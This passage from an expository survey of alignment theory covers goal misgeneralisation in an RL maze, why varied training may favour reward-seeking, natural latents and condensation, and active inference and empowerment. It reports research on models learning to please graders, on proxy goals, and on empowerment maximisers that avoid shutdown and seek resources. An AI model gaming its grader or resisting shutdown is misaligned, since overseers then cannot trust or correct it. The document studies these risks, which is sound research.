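| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it can do so on the way | 126 | 47 |
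| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

At each phase change, regret fell steeply and the LLC rose steeply, and both stayed fairly flat in between. By my count the network has roughly 200,000 weights. A regular model of that size would have an LLC of about 100,000, so even the third phase used very little of the network's capacity.

Elliott and colleagues chose these values of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ because they made both transitions most common. Other settings gave different sequences; with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha$ at 0.6 or 0.7, for example, every run went directly from the first phase to the third.

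The effect of $\gamma$ on timing fits the theory. Taking a route of 14 moves instead of 10 lowers the mouse's discounted return by 0.09 when $\gamma$ is 0.97 but only 0.04 when it is 0.99, so a higher $\gamma$ narrows the gap in regret and should delay the transition. In a formula the team fitted to its runs, raising $\gamma$ from 0.97 to 0.99 delays the move from phase 1 to phase 2 by about 1,000 training steps. The effect of $\alpha$ is harder to reconcile with the theory. Elliott and colleagues argue that a larger $\alpha$ increases the incentive to leave phase 1, but in the same formula, raising $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.7 delays the transition by about 200 steps. They also didn't use the measured LLCs and regrets to predict when the transitions would happen, which would have been a much stricter test.

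### Simplicity and goal misgeneralisation

If training had stopped during the second phase, the mouse would have looked for the corner instead of the cheese its designers wanted it to find. The usual explanation for such a failure is that an early policy is a rough version of the final one, and more training refines it. Elliott and colleagues suggest instead that an early policy may use a quite different method, and that a learner may keep it because it is the better choice for the amount of data so far.

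How long the wrong goal remains favoured depends on how often pursuing it loses reward. If the cheese is always in the corner, both goals have zero regret, and a simpler corner-seeking policy remains favoured however long training lasts. This agrees with earlier experiments, in which mice trained that way went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. A proxy that earns nothing on 1% of levels, where the intended goal would earn 1, has a regret of 0.01. If its LLC is 5 below that of the intended goal, the crossover comes after about 4,170 episodes. Raising the share of such levels to 10% brings the crossover forward to 282 episodes. Training against an adversary that picks high-regret levels should help for the same reason.

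A small misalignment is therefore the hardest to remove in this way. Proofs that an aligned policy is safe usually allow for a little regret, since no real training run reaches the optimum. But any finite amount of training can still select a misaligned policy whose regret is only slightly too high over the aligned one, if the misaligned policy is sufficiently simpler.

Elliott and colleagues extend the argument to two other problems. A reward model may learn that people prefer longer answers, because length is simpler than quality and predicts the preference data nearly as well. An agent trained in many environments may learn to gather resources in all of them, if that is simpler than learning a separate policy for each. The length argument fits known faults of reward models, but the resource argument is a conjecture that the mouse experiment doesn't test. In both cases, the theory gives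 a reason to expect the undesirable policy only if that policy is simpler, which nobody has measured.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A second line of research directly studies which traits spread during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common in a model. These measurements let researchers compare and test explanations that have so far been mostly qualitative. The team checked the framework on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

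An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows why this might happen. Suppose a model reasons explicitly about how to get reward with probability $p$, and then succeeds with probability $s$. Otherwise it relies on habits specific to the environment and succeeds with probability $l$. Its expected reward is

$$R=ps+(1-p)l.$$

Gradient ascent on $R$ changes the log-odds of reward-seeking at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)(s-l)$, and the log-odds of success by local habits at a rate proportional to $(1-p)\,l(1-l)$. If $p=0.001$, $s=0.6$ and $l=0.4$, these rates are 0.0002 and 0.24. The log-odds of success by local habits grow 1,200 times faster, so local habits will probably succeed as often as reward-seeking before reward-seeking becomes at all common.

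If the same amount of training is spread over 1,000 environments and local habits don't transfer between them, each habit gets a thousandth of the practice, and its rate falls to 0.00024. If reward-seeking transfers perfectly, its rate stays at 0.0002, and it can compete. *Physics of RL* defines the critical diversity as the number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs, and the relation is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. The same pattern appeared in simulations with up to 10,000 environments of varying similarity.

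These results assume that reward-seeking gives an average advantage and transfers at least as well as local habits. The model also sorts every run into one of two types and ignores most interactions between them. A commenter on the post noted that arithmetic also transfers widely, and the author agreed that many desirable reasoning skills do. Variety may therefore favour general strategies without favouring reward-seeking in particular. Redwood Research considers reward-seeking a natural candidate because it is simple and requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning, but adds that other goals tied to a model's survival in training share both properties.

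*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives similar dynamics for language models that learn from automatically checked answers. Its equations resemble those for natural selection in biology, in which a type spreads if it does better than average and declines if it does worse. Training can therefore make a correct strategy rarer because a more general one competes with it.

Experimental evidence suggests that general rules can spread in this way. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained models on games in which a familiar tool, a key, usually works but switching to a hammer is sometimes better. In the runs where switching became common, the models learned the rule "after the default fails, try the other tool". They applied it across all nine of the games' rule sets at once, including to decisions where they had almost never tried the hammer.

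Varying the levels reduced the reward for seeking the corner and taught the mouse to find the cheese. But varied environments might also teach a language model to work out what its grader rewards, which would look as successful in training as learning the intended task. The o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues tested increasingly chose what the grader would reward as training went on, but that experiment didn't vary the number of environments.

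### Gradient descent and Bayesian sampling

The posterior in Elliott and colleagues' theorem assigns probability to every region of weight space at once, and that probability can shift between regions however far apart they are. Gradient descent follows a single path and uses only the local slope. It may leave a simple policy before the crossover because there is an easy downhill path nearby, or stay there long after the crossover because there is none. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that the exact relation between the two processes is unknown, and rely on a conjecture that each sudden change in training has a Bayesian counterpart. The opposing staircases fit that conjecture, but they would also fit a simpler account in which gradient descent learns the easy parts of a task first and the harder parts require more precise weights.

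The starting point also matters more in practice than in the theory. In the free energy formula, the prior adds only a constant, which is eventually outweighed as data accumulate. But a real learner collects its own data and cannot reinforce something it never tries. In the key-and-hammer games, training closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original model and the best policy on new problems. But where the model rarely switched to the hammer, training strengthened its existing preference for the key, and it did worse than without training. The theory's estimate of regret would eventually correct for rare runs, but a run with a probability of one in a million will usually appear only after about a million attempts.

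Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a toy model to study how a language model's tendencies before reinforcement learning affect the outcome, including "rich-get-richer" dynamics. If such dynamics are strong in real systems, the data and fine-tuning that come before reinforcement learning may influence a model's goals more than the LLCs of the policies it could reach do.

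### Estimating the LLC, and what it leaves out

No one can calculate the LLC of a large network exactly. The usual estimate comes from disturbing the trained weights at random, with a pull back towards their original values, and measuring how much regret rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\bigl(\mathbb E[G_n(w)]-G_n(w_0)\bigr).$$

If small disturbances to the weights do a lot of damage, the solution needs precise weights and has a high LLC. The estimate depends on how far the weights can move from their trained values. If the pull back towards those values is too weak, the disturbed weights may drift to a better policy, which amounts to training the network further, or to one so bad that its regret reveals little. If the pull is too strong, the rise in regret is too small to distinguish from random noise. Elliott and colleagues set $n\beta$ to 1,000, so an LLC of 329 corresponds to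 an average rise in regret of about 0.33. This is a large rise, since the mouse can never earn more than 1, so the estimate describes a fairly wide neighbourhood of the trained policy, while the definition uses a tiny one.

The method also takes a lot of compute. Each estimate used 5 chains of 6,000 steps with 4,800 levels per step, or 144 million levels, for a small network in a small grid. Other researchers have tracked the LLC in transformers trained on text, where the loss is easier to work with than regret. Applying the method to the reinforcement learning of a frontier model would be much harder, since each run may take a long time and calculating regret requires knowing the best possible return.

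Developers could not infer a policy's goal from its LLC, even if they knew the LLC exactly. A policy that always sent the mouse to the bottom-right corner would need about the same precision in its weights as one that always sent it to the top-left. The LLC also does not measure how complex a goal is. In every run of the mouse experiment, it gradually fell during the third phase while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed, because training was finding simpler ways to compute the same policy. The LLC also depends on the architecture, since a policy that needs precise weights in one network may be easy to represent in another. To predict goal misgeneralisation, developers would need to know the candidate policies in advance and estimate the LLC of each.

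Related techniques may give more specific information. Researchers can estimate an LLC for one part of a network. In language models, this has shown when different components take on different roles. Researchers can also measure how the favoured solutions shift when the mix of training data changes, and then choose data that favour a desired behaviour. Elliott and colleagues suggest using this method to choose training levels for reinforcement learning, much as the adversary does in training for minimax regret.

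## Natural latents: when two agents share concepts

Giving an AI a goal means giving it the concepts in which people express that goal. Someone who wants an AI to protect whales needs its world model to contain something that corresponds to "whale", and the same is true of concepts like "harm" or "consent". Extracting a world model from an agent's behaviour doesn't ensure that its concepts match ours. As Levine points out, the extracted model uses a particular set of variables, and another mind might divide up the world differently.

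Wentworth explained in *The Pointers Problem* that human values depend on latent variables, meaning things in a person's model of the world that the person doesn't directly observe. Suppose an AI tries to learn what you want by showing you pictures from two possible worlds, and in one of them a genocide is taking place in a distant country. If the pictures don't reveal the genocide, you will rank the two worlds about equally, even though you would much prefer the one without it. Your preference is about the genocide itself, so the AI has to find whatever in its own model corresponds to your concept of genocide.

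An AI that makes all the same predictions as you may still have no internal counterpart to your concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that two theories can agree on every observation and still have different internal structures. For example, one model of a series of coin flips might contain a variable for the coin's bias. Another might have no such variable and predict each flip from a running count of heads and tails, yet give exactly the same probabilities.

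### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when one agent can be sure that its concepts translate into another's. Take two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is *natural* over them if it meets two conditions, each up to a small error in bits:

$$I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)\le\varepsilon_{\text{med}},\qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_1)\le\varepsilon_{\text{red}}\ \text{ and }\ H(\Lambda\mid X_2)\le\varepsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

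The first condition, mediation, means that someone who knows $\Lambda$ can learn almost nothing more about one part from the other. The second, redundancy, means that either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$. With more than two parts, the strong version of redundancy requires that each part alone be enough to work out $\Lambda$. A weaker version requires only that you can work out $\Lambda$ from the remaining parts after dropping any one. With two parts, the versions are the same.

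Suppose you flip a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 flips, and initially consider every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each batch then carries about 3.9 bits of information about the other. The table compares three candidates for the natural latent.

| Candidate | Shared information it leaves unexplained (bits) | Uncertainty about it after seeing one batch (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The exact bias | 0 | Unlimited |
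| Which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 contains the bias | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| Which side came up more often in the first batch | 2.9 | At most 0.06 |

The exact bias satisfies mediation perfectly, because nothing but the bias connects the flips. But the exact bias fails redundancy, because a thousand flips only narrow it down to within a few percentage points. The majority side is easy to recover unless the coin is nearly fair, but it fails mediation because it doesn't distinguish a bias of 0.6 from one of 0.9, and both batches reveal that difference. Larger batches don't remove this trade-off. With 100,000 flips in each, you could determine which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 contains the bias to within 0.03 bits. But the batches would also share more detail about the bias, and knowing the tenth would leave 3.9 bits of that shared information unexplained. Choosing finer intervals as the batches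 grow does keep the mediation and redundancy errors small relative to the total information the batches share.

An exact natural latent requires some feature of $X_1$ always to equal some feature of $X_2$, with nothing else connecting the two parts. This is rare outside mathematics. If noise makes every combination of values of $X_1$ and $X_2$ possible, the only feature that always matches is a constant, which is useless as a concept. Practical uses of the theory therefore depend on approximate latents.

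### The translation theorem

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, agree on the probabilities of $X_1$ and $X_2$ but use different latent variables, $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$, each of which satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is a function of every mediating latent Bob could use if and only if hers is natural.

One direction follows from a more general result. If $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation and $\Lambda'$ satisfies redundancy, then

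$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\le\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

The idea is that $\Lambda'$ is information that both parts carry, and everything they have in common passes through $\Lambda$. To get the error terms, first split the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ into what $X_1$ would remove and what would remain:

$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)=I(\Lambda';X_1\mid\Lambda)+H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda,X_1).$$

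The last term is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$, since $X_1$ nearly determines $\Lambda'$. For the other term, if $\Lambda'$ were an exact function of $X_2$, then given $\Lambda$ it would carry no more information about $X_1$ than $X_2$ does, which is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$. Because $X_2$ only nearly determines $\Lambda'$, the bound grows by at most another $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$.

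In the coin example, let $\Lambda$ be the exact bias and $\Lambda'$ be the majority side in the first batch. The mediation error is zero and the redundancy error is 0.058 bits, so someone who knows the bias has at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

The other direction has a short proof. Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, since once $X_1$ is known, $X_2$ adds no information about it, and vice versa. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, each part alone must determine it, which is the redundancy condition. The model that keeps a running count uses this kind of latent. Its count of heads in the first batch gives the majority side exactly, but not the coin's exact bias.

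If a human concept is natural, it is some function of the AI's concepts as long as those explain how the two parts are related, even if they aren't natural themselves. If both agents use natural latents, each can translate the other's. But the theorem doesn't identify the function, which might be a complicated combination of millions of variables. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents, over which parts of the world.

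### Temperature, pressure and distant parts

If a box of gas is at equilibrium, you can estimate its temperature accurately from any small region that still contains a great many molecules. Collisions soon scramble all other details, so once you know the temperature, learning about the molecules in one region gives you almost no information about those in another region some distance away. Temperature is therefore an approximate natural latent over the regions. If you don't know how much gas is in the box, you also need the pressure, which you can measure in any region too. Physicists call such a summary a macrostate.

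A natural latent can connect two times instead of two places. A fly in one of two sealed jars could be anywhere in its jar an hour from now, but it will be in the same jar. The jar it is in is therefore a natural latent between its present and future positions.

The natural abstraction hypothesis extends this idea from gases to everyday concepts. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* divides it into two claims. The first is that most systems affect distant things only through a summary much smaller than the system itself, and that human concepts are typically such summaries. For example, a chair's shape and colour affect someone across the room, but the positions of its atoms do not. The second is that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same summaries.

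Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect the second claim to hold where natural latents exist. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains how the parts are related, so a system with limited capacity has reason to use it when predicting one part from another. It is also the largest variable that can be inferred from each part, so it is useful to a system that must cope with missing or faulty inputs. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have a short list of things a word might mean. None of this proves that a particular training method will produce these concepts.

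### Condensation

A natural latent summarises what all the parts have in common, but many concepts concern only some of them. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, allows for concepts at every level. Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory using the example of an information desk. The staff keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to minimise the amount of text fetched, so material that several answers need goes into one shared notebook. Ordinary compression would produce a single dense file that the clerk would have to unpack for every question.

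In the mathematical version, the questions are variables $X_1,\dots,X_n$, and for each group $S$ of them there may be a latent $Y_S$. The cost of asking about a set $A$ of variables is

$$\sum_{S\,\cap\,A\ne\varnothing}H\bigl(Y_S\mid Y_T\text{ for every larger group }T\supset S\bigr)\ \ge\ H(X_A).$$

The cost counts only the information each latent adds to the broader ones, which the clerk has already read. A condensation is perfect if this cost equals the lower bound for every $A$.

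*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example with three words. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and each word is then one of two words from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". Each word on its own has 2 bits of entropy, any pair has 3, and all three together have 4.

| Where the topic is stored | Cost of words 1 and 2 | Cost of words 2 and 3 | Cost of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
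| Separately with each word | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Once, tagged with all three words | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Once for words 2 and 3, and again with word 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Only the second arrangement is perfect. Its shared latent, the topic, is also a natural latent, since you can infer it from any single word and the words are independent once you know it.

Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same variables must agree in a specific sense. For any group of variables, the group's latent and the latents for all larger groups containing it jointly determine their counterparts in the other condensation, and vice versa. An approximate version covers condensations with imperfect scores. In *A Summary of Condensation*, Gillen and Chiang (2026) prove that any natural latent yields a simple condensation with about twice the error, and that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case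 of Eisenstat's. Conversely, a good condensation yields a weakly natural latent for every subset of the variables. This matters for translating a goal, which is likely to involve concepts at several levels.

Some data have no good condensation. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and a third variable records whether the results match. Any two of these variables are independent, yet together they determine the third. No arrangement can attain the lower bound for every question, because the connection involves all three variables and can't be detected from any one of them. Demski also notes that the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed.

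Eisenstat (2026), in *Research Directions in Condensation*, looks for weaker conditions that would still make concepts nearly unique. *Relating Almost Perfect Condensation Conditions* (2026) shows that scores close to the minimum imply two of these conditions, which resemble redundancy and mediation. Eisenstat finds the present conditions too strict for many natural cases. In a picture of a tree, you may need to see the branches to judge the tree's overall shape, so the concepts "tree" and "branch" don't separate cleanly. Two observers of a random walk might summarise the path by its position at different moments. Their variables then don't match one to one, but a few of one observer's variables together predict each of the other's fairly well. This loose match may be more typical of human concepts than an exact one.

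### Whether human values meet the conditions

Temperature satisfies redundancy because you can estimate it from any region of the gas. Many things people care about lack this redundancy. In Wentworth's example, most parts of the world contain no sign of a genocide. "Fairness" may depend on the history of a whole society, and two people who see different parts of that history may disagree about it. Some goals also involve things that don't exist. If a person wants to please the spirits of their ancestors, an accurate model of the world might include those spirits only as part of what the person believes.

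A concept that fails the conditions can still have a translation. The theorem implies only that some model with the same predictions lacks the concept, and an AI trained on human writing may well have it anyway. A goal also doesn't have to be natural as a whole to be translatable. If a person's utility depends only on concepts that are each natural over some part of the world, an AI that can translate those concepts can translate the utility function too.

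Approximation is a greater worry when the AI is a powerful optimiser, because the error terms are averages. Suppose the AI's version of a yes-or-no concept differs at random from the human version in one case in 10,000. Knowing the AI's version then leaves only about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about the human one, which is an excellent translation by the theorem's standard. But an agent that searches for situations in which its own version scores highly may end up in the rare cases where the two versions differ, as Goodhart's law would predict.

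A dataset may also contain too many natural latents. Adragna points out that "dog" is natural over a collection of dogs, but "grey dog with three legs" is natural over some of them, and a huge number of other subsets have their own natural latents. No AI could learn them all. One could favour the latents that are natural over the largest parts of the world, but some values concern a single person or place.

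### Agents that predict differently

The theorem also assumes that the agents make the same predictions, which no human and AI will do exactly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), by the theory's own developers, shows how badly the theorem's conclusion can fail when predictions differ. Suppose a million-bit message enters a communication channel. Alice is almost certain that it comes out unchanged, and Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of $2^{-50}$. For Alice the message is a natural latent between input and output, while for Bob the natural latent is empty, in both cases with an error of about a billionth of a bit. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction, but their latents differ by a million bits.

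Each agent can partly fix this by using a different latent, a copy of the message with each part randomly redrawn given the rest, instead of the message itself. The agents still disagree about how much information the latent will contain, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each of its values implies about the message. There is a general bound of this kind, but it weakens as the number of variables grows.

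A commenter on the post doubted that the original result was a flaw. One short paper can change how a neuroscientist divides up the brain, so perhaps a small change in evidence should sometimes produce new concepts. Alice and Bob have very different views of the channel, but they wouldn't keep them for long if they could watch it. After 50 output bits that match the input, Bob would consider Alice's view as likely as not. The example is therefore less worrying for concepts both agents have tested against plenty of shared experience, but it remains a problem for situations neither has met, such as a future an advanced AI might create.

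### Evidence from trained networks

Interpretability research has found many recognisable structures inside neural networks. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026) describes language models that represent the days of the week and the months as loops, and image models that arrange colours by hue, saturation and lightness. These findings fit the natural abstraction hypothesis, but the language models learned from text in which people had already used those concepts, so the findings are weak evidence that a system without such text would develop the same ones.

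*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) looked for high-level variables, without specifying them in advance, in a small network trained on a divisibility task. One discovered factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with a concept the researchers expected the network to use. Two other concepts had agreement scores of 0.55 and 0.32, compared with at most 0.14 for controls. The low scores are hard to interpret because the network may have learned a different method, such as a shortcut that works only for numbers up to a million. The paper leaves it to future work to test whether changing such factors reliably alters behaviour on complex tasks.

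Kirchner computed condensation scores for features of small language models, up to GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. The experiments compared sparse autoencoders, which represent the network's activity using only a few features at a time, with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which that activity varies most. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the autoencoder achieved 86% of the best possible improvement in score. It also did better than principal component analysis on the openings of children's stories. On random passages from the web, every method scored within about 0.1 bits of storing each word separately, perhaps because the variables were positions in the passage, which have no consistent meaning in random text.

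In another test, GPT-2 small read five random words and then the first one again, and had to supply the second. The concept to find was which of 50 possible words came first, and principal component analysis clearly scored best. Each autoencoder feature picked out a single word, so it was active 2% of the time and could carry at most 0.14 bits. Each feature from principal component analysis was active for about 20% of the words and could carry up to 0.72 bits. The score thus depends on whether a method's assumptions suit the concept. Kirchner did not test the theory's central claim, that two good condensations agree, but suggests doing so by training two autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing their concepts.

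The researchers who developed natural latents don't recommend applying the theory directly to language models yet. They think anyone who tries is probably confused about natural abstractions, language and agency in general. They plan to complete the core theory of agency before putting it into practice.

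## Free energy and the physical cost of agency

None of the theories discussed so far accounts for the energy an agent needs to think. In these theories, AIXI can compute for ever without using power, and natural latents can be stored without using energy. Real agents use energy and give off heat. Much of the work that connects agency with physics relies on the term "free energy", which has three meanings, and an argument that is sound for one meaning may fail for another.

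### Three quantities with one name

Let $s$ be a hidden state of the world, $o$ an observation, and $p(o,s)$ the joint probability that an agent's model assigns to them. The **statistical free energy** is the surprise of the observation, $-\log_2 p(o)$. Apart from the choice of units, Watanabe's formula approximates this quantity, with a network's weights as the hidden state. Calculating it exactly requires summing $p(o,s)$ over every hidden state, which is often infeasible.

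The **variational free energy** replaces that sum with a quantity that depends on the agent's approximate belief $q(s)$:

$$\mathcal F(q)=\mathbb E_q[-\log_2 p(o,s)]-H(q)=-\log_2 p(o)+\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(s)\,\Vert\,p(s\mid o)\bigr).$$

KL divergence is never negative, so the variational free energy is never below the statistical free energy. The two are equal when $q$ is the exact Bayesian posterior.

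The **physical free energy** is the most work that a system can do at a fixed temperature and volume. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, give the example of a box of gas. If all the molecules move to the left, they can drive a turbine, but if the same energy takes the form of random motion, only part of it can do work. If state $s$ has energy $E(s)$ and $r$ is the probability distribution over states, then

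$$F(r)=\mathbb E_r[E(s)]-kT\ln 2\;H(r)=F_{\text{eq}}+kT\ln 2\;\mathrm{KL}(r\Vert r_{\text{eq}}),$$

where $T$ is the temperature, $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, and "eq" marks the values at equilibrium.

Replacing energy with surprise and setting $kT\ln2$ to 1 turns the physical formula into the variational one. Gottwald and Braun argue that this shared form is the main reason for the shared name, and that the two formulas have quite different motivations. *Information-Theoretic Free Energy as Emotion Potential* (2020) also traces the statistical version to an analogy with physics, but calls all the versions "mathematically equivalent". This is too strong, because the variational quantity exceeds the statistical one whenever the belief is inexact.

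| Link | Kind of link |
|---|---|
| Variational and statistical, when the belief is exact | Identity |
| Variational and statistical, for any other belief | Bound: the variational is higher |
| Physical and variational | Analogy: same formula, different subject |

The analogy between variational and physical free energy gives no way to convert one into the other. A computer that lowers its variational free energy by a third of a bit might use a microjoule or a kilojoule of physical free energy to do so.

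### Active inference, step by step

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed. As *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) describes it, the designer first gives the agent a model of its environment. The agent fits its beliefs to its observations by lowering variational free energy, then picks the actions with the lowest *expected* free energy.

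The doctor from the standard model illustrates the second step. Strains A and B start out equally likely, and a test that is right 80% of the time reads A. That reading had a probability of 0.5, so its surprise is 1 bit. If the doctor still thinks the strains are equally likely, the variational free energy is 1.32 bits. It falls to 1.04 bits if the doctor gives strain A a probability of 0.7, and to its minimum of 1 bit at 0.8, the probability given by Bayes's rule. In a large model, the agent can't apply the rule directly, so it searches a manageable family of beliefs for the one with the lowest free energy.

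The goal enters in the third step, as a probability distribution $C(o)$ over observations. An animal that needs food has a $C$ that makes eating likely and going hungry unlikely. For an action $a$, with $Q$ as the agent's forecast, the expected free energy is

$$G(a)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_{Q(o\mid a)}[-\log_2 C(o)]}_{\text{goal surprise}}-\underbrace{I_Q(s;o\mid a)}_{\text{information gain}}.$$

The agent therefore prefers actions that lead to the observations it wants and actions that teach it something about the hidden state. Da Costa and colleagues write the same quantity as the sum of risk and ambiguity. Risk is the KL divergence between the forecast and the goal, and ambiguity is how uncertain the observation would remain if the agent knew the hidden state.

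Suppose a mouse's $C$ makes food eight times as probable as no food. A familiar path has food 70% of the time, at random. A new path either always has food or never does, and the mouse thinks the two possibilities are equally likely.

| Path | Chance of food | Goal surprise (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Expected free energy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 70% | 1.07 | 0 | 1.07 |
| New | 50% | 1.67 | 1 | 0.67 |

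The active-inference mouse takes the new path even for its last meal, when it can no longer use what it learns. An expected-utility maximiser might also take the new path if it had many meals ahead, because it could return there if it found food.

### When active inference maximises expected utility

Wentworth's identity implies that an agent that minimised only goal surprise would maximise expected utility, with $u(o)=\log_2 C(o)$. Active inference therefore makes the same choice as expected-utility maximisation whenever every available action provides the same information, or when preferences are strong enough to outweigh the differences in information. In the example, the mouse switches to the familiar path once its $C$ makes food more than 32 times as probable as no food.

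With weaker preferences, the objective can give strange results even when the agent observes the state directly. In that case, expected free energy is the KL divergence between the predicted outcome distribution and $C$. Suppose $C$ gives food a probability of 90%, one action always produces food, and another produces it 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.15 bits for the reliable action and 0 for the unreliable one, so the agent picks the unreliable one. It treats $C$ as a distribution to match, whereas an expected-utility maximiser that preferred food would pick the reliable action.

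Da Costa and colleagues remove this effect by concentrating $C$ entirely on the sequences of states with the highest reward. They prove that the standard form of active inference can then choose the actions that maximise reward when it plans one step ahead, but not in general when it plans further. The standard form compares fixed sequences of actions. Suppose a mouse can take a path that has food 70% of the time, or walk to a junction where a light will show which of two arms holds food. Following the light guarantees a meal, but each fixed sequence, such as "junction, then left", succeeds only half the time, so a mouse using the standard form takes the 70% path. A recursive version called sophisticated inference considers what the agent would do after each possible observation. Da Costa and colleagues prove that this version can maximise reward over any finite number of steps. Their proofs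 assume that the agent already knows how its environment works.

### The dark room and the charge of unfalsifiability

According to Friston's free energy principle, anything that persists, such as a cell or an animal, behaves as if it were minimising its surprise over the long run. Critics object that the least surprising place is a dark, silent room, so an animal that minimised surprise would find one and stay there.

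Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on the animal's model. A creature that expects to eat and move about would find a dark room more and more surprising as it grew hungry. The mouse example above supports this. If the mouse could also sit in a dark room that certainly has no food, that option would have an expected free energy of 3.17 bits, the worst of the three.

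This answers the objection, but only because the designer put a desire for food into $C$. With a $C$ that favoured darkness, the same mouse would sit in the dark. $C$ also can't be an ordinary forecast that the animal learns from experience, because an animal raised in a dark room would then come to prefer darkness. So the principle doesn't specify what an animal wants, and biologists have to work that out from its evolution or by observing it.

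A second objection is that no observation could refute the principle. Any behaviour minimises expected free energy for some model and some $C$, just as any behaviour maximises some utility function. Friston accepts that the principle cannot be falsified and compares it to Hamilton's principle, from which physicists derive equations of motion. On this view, experiments test the models that researchers build with the principle.

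The comparison is fair, but it sets a high standard. Hamilton's principle makes predictions only after a physicist has specified the forces, but the same simple specification then works in thousands of experiments. Active inference can also make risky predictions if researchers fix the model and $C$ before they collect data. One such test would be whether an animal takes an uninformative path to its last meal. Da Costa and colleagues cite studies in which active inference often, but not always, matched or beat reinforcement learning on tasks that involve collecting rewards, with marked improvements in volatile environments. Those results support active inference as a method for building agents, but they are not evidence that everything that persists works this way.

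### Empowerment

Active inference needs a goal distribution, but empowerment needs no goal at all. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent can influence what it will later observe. It is the capacity, in bits, of the channel from the agent's next $n$ actions to its observation at the end:

$$\mathfrak E=\max_{p(a_{1:n})} I(A_{1:n};O_n).$$

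If the agent can reliably bring about any of $N$ distinguishable observations, its empowerment is $\log_2 N$ bits. An example is a robot on a tiled floor that can see which tile it is on and can stay put or move one tile in any of four directions.

| Robot's position | Tiles within one move | Empowerment, one move (bits) | Tiles within two moves | Empowerment, two moves (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
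| Locked in a cupboard | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Corner of a room | 3 | 1.58 | 6 | 2.58 |
| Middle of a room | 5 | 2.32 | 13 | 3.70 |

If the robot's wheels slipped so badly that every command moved it at random, it would see many different tiles but have no empowerment, because its choice of command would not affect which tile it reached.

Empowerment resembles power-seeking because a robot that maximised this quantity would leave the corner, stay out of cupboards and keep its battery charged, whatever its designers wanted it for. At the fork that illustrates the power-seeking theorems, shutdown offers 0 bits of empowerment and the junction with three end states offers 1.58. An empowerment maximiser would therefore never choose shutdown, whereas a quarter of reward functions in those theorems favour it. In *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, Kapelko (2026)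 classes resource acquisition and freedom from interference as forms of empowerment, and self-preservation as a mixture of empowerment and curiosity. Kapelko admits that the underlying definition of agency rests on weak formal grounds, and classifying these goals in this way doesn't show that trained systems will seek any of them.

Empowerment also measures how many options an agent has, whether or not they matter. Thorstad's Dreamland has nine states in which the agent only counts sheep. It would offer 3.17 bits of empowerment, so an empowerment maximiser would choose it over the junction and do no harm there.

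The original definition of empowerment assumes that the agent commits to its actions in advance. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* uses a later version that lets the agent react to what it observes, and pairs it with *plasticity*, the extent to which observations can influence the agent's actions. An agent's plasticity is its environment's empowerment. For any agent and environment, the information that flows from actions to observations and the information that flows from observations to actions add up to the total information that the two sequences share. The paper proves that plasticity and empowerment can therefore conflict.

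Applied to actual behaviour, this measure of influence gives a score of 0 to any agent that follows a deterministic rule, even if its actions change the world enormously. The agent's past observations already fix every action, so it adds no information of its own. Empowerment describes what an agent's position and body would allow, so it can be used to show that a system has the means to do harm, but not that the system is trying to.

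### Landauer's limit and the cost of useless memory

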